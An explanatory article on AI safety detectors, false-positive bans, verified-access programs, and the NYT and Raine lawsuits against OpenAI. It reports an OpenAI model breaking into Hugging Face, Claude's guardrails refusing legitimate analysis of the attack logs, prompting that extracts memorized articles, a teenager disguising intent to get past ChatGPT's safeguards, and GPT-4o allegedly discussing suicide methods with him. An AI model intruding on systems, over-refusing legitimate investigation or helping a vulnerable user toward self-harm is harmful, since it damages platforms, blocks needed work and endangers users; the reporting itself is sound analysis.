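Overly sensitive detectors can still obstruct research that the public needs. 凤凰网 recounts that after an internal OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with Claude. Claude's guardrails treated the attack logs as an attack and refused much of the work. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (anyone can download and run it), to reconstruct about 17,000 of the intruder's actions. Anthropic presumably didn't intend its safeguards to hinder an investigation of OpenAI's failure.

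### How a good detector can be wrong nine times out of ten

Even a good detector can make mistakes like these. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has 10 million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to attackers. Its detector catches 99% of the attackers and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else.

| Hypothetical group | Accounts | Share flagged | Accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 1,000 | 99% | 990 |
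| Everyone else | 9,999,000 | 0.1% | 9,999 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | about 0.11% | 10,989 |

About 91% of the flagged accounts (9,999 of 10,989) belong to innocent people. Innocent users outnumber attackers by almost 10,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate can produce more false flags than there are attackers. If the company banned every flagged account, it would ban about ten innocent users for each attacker. A detector with a tenth of the error rate would still flag about 1,000 innocent users, roughly the number of attackers it caught.

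The company could wait for a second flag before acting, but the detector's errors aren't random. Someone who spends a month on a television's firmware will trip the detector on the second day for the same reason as on the first, so the second flag adds almost no new information about that person. If the errors were random, only about 10 of the 9,999 innocent users would trip it again, compared with 980 of the attackers, and about 99% of the twice-flagged accounts would belong to attackers.

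For the same reason, the detector wrongly flags some groups more often than others. Suppose 10,000 of the innocent users do security work and the detector flags 30% of them. The overall error rate could still be 0.1%, even though the rate for these researchers is 300 times higher. A company that looks only at the average could sincerely believe that its safeguards hardly affect legitimate users.

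A company can't remove this problem by tuning the detector, because a looser setting lets more attackers through. Matt Brown, a security researcher who analyzes household devices, thinks the labs err on the strict side because they are under pressure not to help criminals. A company can, however, choose how severe the consequences of a false flag are for the user. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it sent suspicious traffic to a less capable model, much as Anthropic does now. It admitted in *Cyber Safety* that legitimate work might be flagged, and said it planned to move "from account-level safety checks to request-level checks in most cases". OpenAI now does check individual requests, and its *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that a notice of such a check does not mean OpenAI has found that they broke the rules. The October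 bans show that account-level penalties continued alongside those checks.

Some researchers have stopped relying on the companies' judgment, much as others had turned to Meta's Llama models by early 2024. Brown told 404 Media that he was buying hardware to run models himself. He had recently used an open-weight model to find hidden Bluetooth commands in the gas monitor on his propane tank. Ordinary owners who want to know what their television sends to its maker usually lack the computer and the skill to run a model this way.

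### What verified access covers

Both companies let people prove who they are and then loosen the cybersecurity safeguards for them. This addresses the cause of the false flags, because it gives the company information about the user that no classifier can get from a request. OpenAI started its program in February 2026 with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) and now calls it Daybreak. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers since October 6. Each company has one tier open to individuals.

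| | Anthropic's Defense Access | OpenAI's Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organizations with a paid plan | Adults with an eligible paid plan, organizations, governments |
| What an individual must provide | Government photo ID, possibly a live selfie, and a description of the security work | Proof of identity, plus a physical security key for signing in |
| What it unlocks | Fewer blocks on malware analysis, incident response and checking reported flaws, on models such as Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
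| What only organizations can apply for | Authorized break-in tests and writing exploits | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, and specialized cyber models |

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven. That is far better than the programs of early 2024, whose applicants sometimes never heard back. Anthropic says it also wants to admit independent researchers and bug bounty hunters, so log4j could probably qualify. Someone who only wants to remove ads from a television fits less well, since both programs are for security work. In February, OpenAI wrote that its goal was for "very few users" to need its program.

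Neither program covers testing the company's own product. OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems that users own, operate or have explicit permission to test, and ChatGPT belongs to OpenAI. Approved users must also follow the usage policies, which ban unsolicited safety testing. Anthropic's program relaxes only the cybersecurity safeguards. The usage policy still applies in full, including the clause that requires authorization to test Claude's guardrails, and the program's rules do not treat approval as that authorization. If Figueroa joined both programs today, he could get more help attacking his employer's software, but he would have no more right than before to jailbreak ChatGPT. Anthropic's program would not help someone measure how Claude responds to suicidal users, because it does not change those safeguards.

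Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw approval "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies, and it normally requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse. OpenAI has removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue because of a fault in its own verification process. It apologized and invited them to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access. Its support staff cannot overrule a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. Both companies tell approved users to expect some blocks on legitimate work.

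### Appeals, and who gets heard

OpenAI includes an appeal link in its ban notices and offers a web form for users who can't find the email. OpenAI asks users to explain why the decision was a mistake, which is difficult if they don't know what they did. One developer complained in *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement* that the warning didn't identify the prompt or the part of the policy at issue. The developer was building ordinary business software, with logins and backups, and could not tell what to avoid next time.

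The forum posts also raise doubts about whether a person reads the appeals. The refusal sent to the recruiter tanwe ruled out further appeals in a sentence that other users had quoted from unrelated cases. In *Caught in a False-Positive Wave?*, a user who ran a small bot for writing video scripts reported a rejection within seconds. A person could review an appeal and still send a standard reply, but almost certainly not within seconds. People whose appeals succeed have little reason to post on a complaints forum, so these cases can't show how often the process fails.

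In the second half of 2024, Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts, received 36,000 appeals and overturned 1,500 bans (Anthropic, 2025). In the second half of 2025, it banned 1.45 million accounts (Anthropic, 2026). It received 52,000 appeals in that period and overturned 1,700 bans, according to the campaign site No AI Lockout, which took its numbers from Anthropic. About 4% of appeals succeeded in the first period and 3% in the second. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months.

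The low success rate could mean either that the bans were accurate or that the appeals were a formality. Most of the banned accounts may have belonged to spammers who never intended to appeal, and some innocent people probably gave up or opened an account elsewhere. The totals also combine every kind of violation, including use from countries Anthropic doesn't serve, so readers can't tell from them how security researchers fared. A more useful figure would be the share of bans in a random sample that a new reviewer would reverse, because the sample would include people who never appealed.

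Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains that people banned from its consumer plans for violating the usage policy can still log in to export their data. A tester banned by mistake can therefore save the conversations before they disappear and use them in an appeal or a publication.

Users with an audience can also contest a ban publicly. By the time OpenAI restored log4j's account, the ban had been a public controversy for more than a week. Eric S. Raymond, a well-known open-source programmer, had attacked the AI companies' restrictions, and an OpenAI engineer had replied in public. The attention may not have caused the reinstatement, since an ordinary review might have reached the same result. After a formal appeal failed, tanwe, who had no obvious following, got a support ticket from OpenAI staff only after posting on the company's forum. No AI Lockout argues that a private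 appeal should get the same real review that a public post can sometimes force. The Chinese-speaking user who lost a four-year-old account had complained eleven days before log4j did, and it is not publicly known whether OpenAI restored that account.

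## The New York Times lawsuit and OpenAI's claim that its evidence came from hacking

On December 27, 2023, the New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles without permission to build ChatGPT. It attached a hundred examples of GPT-4, one of the models behind ChatGPT, reproducing Times articles almost word for word. OpenAI could have stopped further testing by banning the testers, but that would not have removed the examples from the court file. Two months later, OpenAI told the court that the newspaper had paid someone to hack its products to get the examples.

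### A hundred articles cut in two

The examples make up Exhibit J of the complaint. The testers gave GPT-4 the first part of each article and let it write the rest. The New York Times (2023) printed each prompt with GPT-4's continuation and the article's real text, marking identical passages in red.

The prompts vary greatly in length. For a 2012 article on why Apple makes iPhones abroad, the testers supplied the first eight paragraphs, ending mid-sentence. GPT-4 got the rest of that sentence slightly wrong and then matched the article for about 300 words. For a 2020 investigation of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, the prompt was only seven words: "Until recently, Hoan Ton-That's greatest hits included". GPT-4 finished the sentence exactly as the Times had and continued with the article.

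The model also made mistakes. In an article on taxi loans, it skipped a passage about the $855 million that New York City had earned from taxi medallions. In an article on giant hornets, it reproduced several paragraphs and then invented a meeting of scientists in Olympia, Washington. At that point, the real article describes a man finding a dead hornet on his porch.

Such mistakes are typical of memorization. *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs*, a study prompted by the lawsuit, explains that a language model stores text only indirectly, by learning which words tend to follow others. If the model has learned an article well enough, the word it predicts as most likely is the article's actual next word, hundreds of times in a row, until it gets one wrong and continues with text that is merely plausible. The Times argued, in a passage of the complaint that HackerNoon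 reproduces, that these memorized articles were themselves unauthorized copies held inside the model.

### "Paid someone to hack"

In its first reply, made publicly in January 2024, OpenAI accused the Times of "not telling the full story" and called regurgitation, or word-for-word copying, a "rare bug" (Metz, 2024, *OpenAI accuses New York Times of ‘not telling the full story’*).

OpenAI made the hacking accusation on February 26, in a motion asking the judge to dismiss parts of the case. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024) quotes the motion's opening, which alleged that the Times "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products" and needed "tens of thousands of attempts" to get its "highly anomalous results". OpenAI wrote that the Times had succeeded only by exploiting a bug with "deceptive prompts that blatantly violate OpenAI's terms of use". TorrentFreak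 (2024) quotes OpenAI's further objection that the testers had to feed the model parts of the articles they were trying to get from it.

OpenAI claimed that the Times's evidence came from hacking, but it did not accuse the newspaper of breaking an anti-hacking law such as the CFAA. Carrier Management (2024) reported that OpenAI also did not name the "hired gun" it said the newspaper had used. In its motion, OpenAI (2024) argued that some claims were too old, that the Times had not shown that OpenAI was liable for its users' infringement, that the claims about removed copyright notices failed, and that federal copyright law displaced a misappropriation claim. The judge could rule on these arguments without deciding whether anyone had hacked anything, and OpenAI did not ask for Exhibit J to be excluded.

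The Times replied on March 11 that the accusation was "as irrelevant as it is false". It said its testers had simply prompted GPT-4 with the first few words or sentences of articles, according to the passage quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024). This describes the Clearview example fairly but understates the prompting in the iPhone one. The newspaper also argued that OpenAI's "true grievance" was what the investigation had exposed, as quoted in Law360's *NY Times Says OpenAI Is 'Grandstanding' In Dismissal Bid* (2024).

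### Two arguments in one accusation

In its accusation, OpenAI argued that the examples are unrepresentative, because people do not normally use ChatGPT this way and would not get these results if they did. It also argued that the Times did something wrong to obtain the examples.

The first argument matters to the merits of the case because OpenAI's main defense is fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission. Courts consider, among other things, whether the use harms the market for the original. If ChatGPT readily reproduced Times articles, fewer people would need a subscription. If extracting one takes a specialist hundreds of tries, the outputs do little damage to subscriptions, although the Times can still object to OpenAI's copying during training. The law professor Matthew Sag later supported OpenAI on this point, arguing in *Brief of Amicus Curiae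 Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that courts should judge a model by its outputs "under realistic conditions".

The second argument doesn't affect whether the examples are genuine. If a tenant breaks the lease by drilling into a wall and finds asbestos, the asbestos is still real. Deception could have made the examples worthless if the prompts had contained the text that GPT-4 repeated, but the testers withheld the second half of each article, and the matching passages come from that half. Even a deceptive prompt can't make a model recite 300 words of an article that it has never learned and can't look up.

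One legitimate reason to forbid extracting training data is that a model may have memorized other people's private information. But the Times was extracting its own published articles, and the harm to OpenAI was that the examples helped the Times in its lawsuit.

### What a success rate of 0.5% would mean

OpenAI did not give an exact number of attempts in the opening of its motion, and Exhibit J includes only successful attempts. If, for example, the testers had made 20,000 attempts and got 100 copies, their success rate would have been 0.5%.

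How often ordinary users would get a copy depends on both this rate and how often they write such prompts. If one conversation in a million contained the opening of a Times article and a request to continue it, and 0.5% of those requests succeeded, one conversation in 200 million would produce a copy. But someone determined to get an article could keep trying. After 200 independent attempts at 0.5% each, the chance of at least one success would be about 63%.

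Nor is the rate the share of articles that the model has memorized. Two very different tests could produce it:

| Hypothetical test | Attempts | Copies | Success rate per attempt | Share of tested articles copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 articles, one attempt each | 20,000 | 100 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 100 articles, 200 attempts each, one copy of each | 20,000 | 100 | 0.5% | 100% |

In the first test, the model copied one article in 200, although it might have copied more with further attempts. In the second, it had memorized every article the testers tried. The overall rate alone isn't enough to tell the two tests apart. Even the first result would apply to the whole archive only if the testers had chosen articles at random, and a lawyer looking for good examples would sensibly start with famous ones.

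Even if few attempts produce a copy, a single 300-word copy is very strong evidence that the model memorized the text rather than matched it by chance. If a model had never seen the iPhone article but guessed each next word correctly 90% of the time, which is far better than any model could do with unfamiliar prose, its chance of getting 300 words in a row right would be 0.9^300, or about 2 in 100 trillion. With 20,000 attempts, the chance would rise to roughly 4 in 10 billion. The failed attempts matter only for estimating how common copying is.

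### Whether breaking the terms keeps evidence out of court

US federal courts do not normally exclude evidence because obtaining it breached a contract. Under Rule 402 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, relevant evidence is admissible unless the Constitution, a federal statute, or a rule made under the Supreme Court's authority provides otherwise, and terms of service are none of these. The rule against illegally seized evidence restrains police and other officials, mainly in criminal cases, while the Times is a private company in a civil case. If the Times's testers did break OpenAI's terms, OpenAI's remedy would be a contract claim, for which it would usually have to prove a loss.

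Rule 403 allows judges to exclude evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice or of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. OpenAI could use this rule to argue that a jury would mistake a hundred selected successes for normal behavior, but the usual solution is to let OpenAI present the failures too. Courts can also punish a party for obtaining evidence improperly. In *Fayemi v. Hambrecht & Quist* (1997), a New York federal court considered barring a fired employee from using information he had taken from his former employer, but decided against it because of the employer's own misconduct. Typing its own articles into a chatbot, as the Times did, is also much less serious than sneaking documents out of an office.

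Courts have long accepted evidence from copyright owners who test a suspected infringer. In *Olan Mills v. Linn Photo* (1994), a portrait studio sent an investigator to a photo lab to have its copyrighted pictures copied. The lab argued that the studio had authorized the copies by asking for them, but a federal appeals court disagreed. Without such tests, owners would often have no way to prove how a company or its AI model uses their work.

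A defendant can also plead "unclean hands", the principle that a court should not help someone who has acted wrongly in the same matter. The misconduct must be serious, usually involving bad faith, and closely connected to the claim. The leading case is *Keystone Driller v. General Excavator* (1933). A patent owner had paid a man to conceal an earlier use of the invention, won a lawsuit, and relied on that victory in later suits. The Supreme Court refused to help the owner because the misconduct had an "immediate and necessary relation" to what the owner was asking for.

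The Times's case is very different. Its copyrights do not depend on anything its testers did, and OpenAI had trained GPT-4 before they typed their first prompt. OpenAI would have a better argument if the Times claimed that the outputs elicited by its own consultant were the infringement it wanted stopped. Even then, unclean hands traditionally blocks injunctions and similar orders more than damages, and the publishers want damages for each article. (Whether a user's breach can defeat a claim over an injury to that user is a separate question.)

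### What the judge did with Exhibit J

On April 4, 2025, Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss the claims of contributory infringement, which hold a company responsible for knowingly helping others infringe. His reasons included the examples. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) quotes him citing "more than 100 pages" of them in Exhibit J, along with "widely publicized" reports of users getting infringing text. Bloomberg Law's *Examples Boosted News Outlets’ OpenAI Claims, Judge Says* (2025) also treats the outputs as important to the result.

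At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim, so Stein did not rule on whether the examples were typical. OpenAI lost little, since it could still raise that point later with evidence. But the Times still benefited from Exhibit J despite the accusation of hacking, which it did not need to disprove.

OpenAI also lost its argument that the Times had sued too late. In the same motion that faulted the newspaper for investigating too hard, OpenAI contended that the Times, as a "sophisticated publisher", should have acted promptly on signs of infringement. Stein found that OpenAI had not shown that the Times had any such notice, according to a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025).

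In the same ruling, Stein dismissed the Times's claim that OpenAI had stripped copyright information from articles, but let similar claims by the Daily News and the Center for Investigative Reporting continue. The part of the ruling that relied on Exhibit J may not stand, because the Supreme Court changed the standard for contributory infringement in *Cox v. Sony* in 2026, and OpenAI asked for judgment on that basis. The New York Times (2026) responded in June by asking permission to amend its complaint. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the court dismissed further claims on August 6.

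### Who has to reveal the failed tests

Judging whether a tester's successes are typical requires seeing the failures too. The first important ruling on this came in another copyright case, *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, which a group of authors brought in California. Their complaint included ChatGPT outputs, and OpenAI demanded their account settings and the rest of their tests, including those in which ChatGPT had not reproduced or summarized their books.

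The authors refused, citing the work-product doctrine, which generally lets parties withhold material they prepared for a lawsuit. On June 24, 2024, a magistrate judge (a junior federal judge who handles many pretrial disputes) sided with OpenAI. He ordered the authors to hand over the settings and all of their test results from before the suit, according to the law firm Duane Morris (2024). OpenAI had called the published results "cherry-picked".

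District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín reversed the order on August 8. She reasoned that because the lawyers had written the prompts, the prompts contained "counsel's mental impressions and opinions" about how to question ChatGPT, as quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs Production Order Granted* (2024). She found that the authors had not given up this protection by including some results in their complaint. Mealey's' *After Dismissing UCL Claim, Judge Relieves Plaintiffs Of ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reported that the protection applied even though the other results would be relevant to the case.

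The decision means lawyers don't have to show their opponents every idea that failed, but it also prevents anyone outside the legal team from calculating a success rate. OpenAI's complaint about cherry-picking was reasonable, and it could still run its own tests after the ruling. The protection covers only work done for litigation, so an academic or journalist who tests a chatbot for publication can't rely on it. They also have a good reason to publish their failures, because readers will then trust their successes more.

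*Tremblay* does not bind the New York court, where OpenAI tried again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI asked Magistrate Judge Ona Wang to order the Times to produce the prompts and outputs behind Exhibit J, and sought to question under oath the consultant who had worked on it. Federal rules normally shield consultants who will not testify at trial. Still, these requests were a much better way to pursue the argument than an accusation of hacking. If the records showed tens of thousands of failures, OpenAI could present that number to a jury. It is not clear how OpenAI counted the attempts in 2024, though it presumably used its own logs.

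### Twenty million conversations

The best evidence about ordinary users is what they typed, and only OpenAI had it. In May 2025, *Order* (Wang, 2025) required OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had chosen to delete. OpenAI objected that this violated the privacy of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. In October, the two sides agreed to end the continuing duty through the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025).

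OpenAI says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The dispute narrowed to a sample of 20 million, from which OpenAI would remove identifying details. OpenAI (2025) objected that more than 99.99% of these conversations had nothing to do with the publishers' claims, and said the publishers conceded this. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the sample anyway, finding the conversations relevant and the privacy safeguards adequate. Stein upheld her order on January 5, 2026. OpenAI had wanted to hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works, according to the National Law Review (2026).

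The privacy objection was serious, since people tell ChatGPT things they would not want a newspaper's lawyers to read. But calculating how often ChatGPT copied text also required the conversations without copied text. A few dozen chats with copied text could be out of a hundred or out of 20 million. Like the plaintiffs in *Tremblay*, who had kept their failed prompts private, OpenAI wanted to withhold the conversations that showed no copying, although these would turn out to support its case.

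Two months later, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, from before it installed a filter to block the regurgitation of books and news articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Logs from after the installation measure how well the model and the filter work together, so they can't establish how much text the model had memorized or what it gave to earlier users.

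On July 9, 2026, the Times, the Daily News and 15 other media organizations asked the court to punish OpenAI for withholding evidence, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Their joint filing, News Plaintiffs (2026), accused OpenAI of misrepresenting its ability to search its own training data. If the publishers could search that data fully, they would have less need to prompt OpenAI's models to find out whether an article was in it.

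In August 2025, OpenAI also sought evidence of ordinary use, requesting more than 80,000 logs from an internal tool that Times employees used to access OpenAI's models. It wanted the logs as evidence of uses that don't infringe copyright, and the Times called them irrelevant, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Push for Records on Times’ Use of ChatGPT Tool* (2025).

### What larger tests found

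On September 4, 2026, OpenAI asked Stein to decide the news publishers' claims without a trial. This time, it gave numbers to support its claim that regurgitation is rare. The figures below come from its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), whose conclusions the publishers dispute.

| Test | Size | Result, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert searched real conversations | 20 million conversations | 24 cases of verbatim regurgitation |
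| OpenAI's expert asked about 710 randomly chosen articles | Over 68,000 outputs | None |
| OpenAI's expert tried to force out 19 randomly chosen articles | Over 9,400 prompts | On average, 2.3% of an article's content |
| Experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis tried to force out articles | Over 250 million prompts | Parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works; on average, under 4.4% of each |

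The first result, 24 cases in 20 million conversations, is the most relevant to ordinary use. That is a rate of 0.00012%, and the experts for the Times and the Daily News group found 0.00011%. The longest passages OpenAI reports from the searches were 29 and 43 words, far shorter than the 300 words in Exhibit J. This is good evidence that the exhibit does not show what users normally get, and OpenAI was right about that in 2024.

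Even a tiny rate can produce many copies in a product this popular. OpenAI says that more than a billion people use its models each week. If each had just one conversation, a rate of 0.00012% would mean about 1,200 cases a week. Most conversations also have nothing to do with news, so the overall rate is weak evidence of what happens when someone asks for an article.

The last row is harder to interpret. The publishers' experts used unreleased models and settings that ChatGPT users don't have, so their results measure what the models have memorized more than what customers see. OpenAI presents 2.6% as a small share, but the news publishers are suing over 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*), and 2.6% of that would be about 280,000. The true figure must be lower, because OpenAI gives only a ceiling and the tests covered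 three of the five publisher groups. Even so, the models could probably reproduce parts of more articles than the hundred in Exhibit J.

OpenAI's expert used what the company calls "adversarial" prompts, the same general approach it had condemned the Times for using. By citing the results, OpenAI accepted that deliberate attempts to force text out of a model can be informative, though it did not break its terms by testing its own models. Its objection to Exhibit J makes more sense as a complaint about how the Times selected its examples than about how it obtained them. On its public page about the lawsuit, OpenAI still describes the newspaper's prompting as "a clear misuse of our products".

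### Where the case stood in late 2026

Both sides have asked Stein to rule on fair use without a trial. The Trump administration sided with OpenAI (AFP, *US government sides with OpenAI in New York Times copyright lawsuit*, The New Indian Express, 2026). According to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026), Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups and individuals on November 6 and had not ruled on fair use as of November 11. A proposed brief from the Wikimedia Foundation takes neither side. The foundation thinks training the models was probably fair use, but fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably is not.

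The publishers now rely on terms of use themselves. OpenAI argues that the publishers implicitly permitted ChatGPT to fetch their pages, because they knew how to block its software but waited months to do so. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), the publishers answer that they had objected through their terms of use, by blocking bots and by suing. Citing terms to show that they never consented to the copying is a more direct use of a contract than citing terms to discredit a test.

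In September 2026, OpenAI told the court that the plaintiffs' lawyers had not disclosed that they funded one of the main studies they cited. OpenAI says the court granted its motion on October 6 and the plaintiffs withdrew the study. Undisclosed funding gives a judge a reason to doubt a study's results, but a breach of OpenAI's terms would not have made the text in Exhibit J less credible.

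## The Raine lawsuit and breach of terms as a defense

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. He had started using ChatGPT regularly the previous September, mostly for schoolwork, and over the following months he began confiding in it about his suicidal thoughts. On August 26, 2025, his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. OpenAI argued in its defense, among other things, that Adam had broken its terms of use.

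OpenAI invoked its rules after Adam's death, when his parents presented his conversations as evidence that its safeguards had failed. Unlike the Times's consultant, Adam was not testing ChatGPT, and this dispute isn't about a ban. If a court fully accepted OpenAI's argument, the same conversations would become evidence that Adam had misbehaved.

### What the parents allege

The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by the family's lawyers, Edelson PC, in autumn 2025, alleges that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with Adam, discouraged him from letting his family see his distress, and offered to draft a note. His parents' main claims are that GPT-4o, the model he used, was defectively designed and that OpenAI failed to warn users of its dangers. They bring both claims in negligence and in strict liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable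 care.

Most of the complaint concerns how OpenAI designed the product. GPT-4o stored personal details from earlier chats by default, wrote as if it felt empathy, and agreed with users too readily. OpenAI admitted that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". Until May 2024, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. Five days before launching GPT-4o, the company replaced that rule with an instruction to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead.

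The complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that no safeguard ever ended a conversation or alerted his parents. It contrasts this with copyright, where ChatGPT refuses to supply the full text of a protected book. The lawyers cite a June 2025 hearing in the New York copyright litigation to show that OpenAI can stop a conversation when it wants to.

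A person in crisis who gets a flat refusal may not look for help anywhere else, so OpenAI had a respectable reason to keep the model talking. The family's case is stronger on what happened when the model did so for months. On the day they sued, OpenAI published a blog post acknowledging that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". According to the complaint, GPT-4o had a perfect score on OpenAI's single-prompt test for self-harm instructions. When OpenAI later tested it with multi-turn conversations, the score fell to 73.5%. The later test may also have used harder examples, so the length of the conversations might not explain the whole drop.

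### What OpenAI answered

OpenAI filed its answer on November 25, 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes it as calling the death "a tragedy" but "not caused by ChatGPT". OpenAI said that Adam had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times" (Carrier Management), and that he had described reaching out to people around him and being ignored.

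In a sentence quoted by Futurism, OpenAI argued that, to the extent that anything caused Adam's death, it was at least in part his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* (Lawler, 2025) lists three rules that the company cited: users under 18 need a parent's or guardian's consent, nobody may use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and nobody may bypass its protective measures.

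According to TechSpot, OpenAI also cited a term under which users agree not to rely on the model's output "as a sole source of truth or factual information". That term has little to do with this case, because the parents do not claim that their son died because he believed false information.

OpenAI also invoked Section 230, a US law that prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. For example, the law protects a forum from liability for its members' posts. To use it here, OpenAI would have to persuade a court that ChatGPT's replies were someone else's information, even though OpenAI's own model wrote them.

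Defense lawyers usually list every defense they might need because a court may not let them add one later, so the misuse argument's inclusion in OpenAI's answer doesn't show how heavily the company would rely on it at trial. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing". According to PC Gamer, he said OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". His objection has merit for the self-harm rule in particular, because OpenAI's contract forbade using ChatGPT for self-harm while OpenAI instructed the model to stay in conversations about it.

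### The missing context

OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objects that the original complaint used "selective portions of his chats that require more context". As with the Times's hundred articles, the objection is fair, because one side selected the evidence, and the remedy is to look at the rest. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal to limit how much sensitive material became public. According to an update on the same page, by December 17 the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed, which they probably would not have done if they wanted to hide the context.

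Even if each of the 100 referrals answered a different one of the 377 flagged messages, roughly 270 flagged messages would have received none. The count also doesn't show what else those replies contained, since a model can recommend a crisis line and then answer the dangerous question anyway. Still, the referrals are relevant to whether OpenAI made a serious effort, and a jury should hear about them.

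### When misuse excuses a manufacturer

California recognizes misuse as a narrow defense to a product claim. Under the state's standard jury instruction, the manufacturer must prove that the misuse was "so highly extraordinary" that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, and that it should count as the sole cause of the harm. Manufacturers must take foreseeable misuse into account when they design a product.

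The California Supreme Court applied this idea in *Cronin v. J.B.E. Olson* (1972). A bread truck crashed, a metal fastener broke, and the trays behind the driver pushed him through the windshield. The court held that manufacturers must expect collisions, even though a collision is not an intended use of a truck. In *Chavez v. Glock* (2012), a three-year-old found his father's pistol in the family truck and shot his father, a police officer. An appeals court let the officer pursue his claim that the gun's design was defective, although gun makers do not intend young children to fire their guns.

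The word "unforeseeable" in OpenAI's answer matters most to this defense. It matters much more than "unauthorized" because OpenAI controls which uses it authorizes, but not what a reasonable company would expect teenagers to do. Its usage policy may even hurt its case, because a company has little reason to ban something it never imagined anyone would do. The ban on using ChatGPT for self-harm is evidence that OpenAI expected some users to try, and so are its instructions to the model on how to respond to them.

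The scale of the problem supports the same conclusion. The complaint quotes a September 2025 interview in which Altman estimated that "about 1,500 people a week" had probably talked about suicide with ChatGPT and gone on to die. He said this five months after Adam's death, so it isn't direct evidence of what OpenAI knew beforehand, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could have made a similar estimate at any time.

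OpenAI's better argument is that nobody could have foreseen how Adam got the answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, the company says he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get around the warnings. The transcripts should show how often he did. The complaint describes exchanges without any disguise, including one on his last night in which the model replied, "I know what you're asking". Giving a false reason for a dangerous question is also hardly unusual, since people who test chatbots routinely do it.

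All of this assumes that ChatGPT is a product. The parents assert this in their complaint, but if a court decided that ChatGPT is a service, their strict liability claims would fail and they would have to prove negligence. Foreseeability would remain central, because a company has to take reasonable care only against harm it could have anticipated.

### Sharing the blame

Even if Adam's conduct was foreseeable, it could reduce the damages OpenAI owes. California juries divide responsibility by percentage, a system called comparative fault, and the state's Supreme Court extended it to strict liability in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978). In that case, a driver died after being thrown from a car with an allegedly defective door latch, and there was evidence he had been drunk and not wearing his seat belt. The court allowed juries to reduce the damages in such cases without excusing the manufacturer.

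In a hypothetical case where a jury set the Raines' damages at $10 million and assigned 30% of the fault to Adam, OpenAI would owe $7 million. Even at 90%, it would owe $1 million, whereas a successful misuse defense would reduce the amount to zero. OpenAI alleges that misuse caused the harm "in whole or in part", which covers both a partial reduction and a complete defense. Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide* lists comparative fault among OpenAI's defenses.

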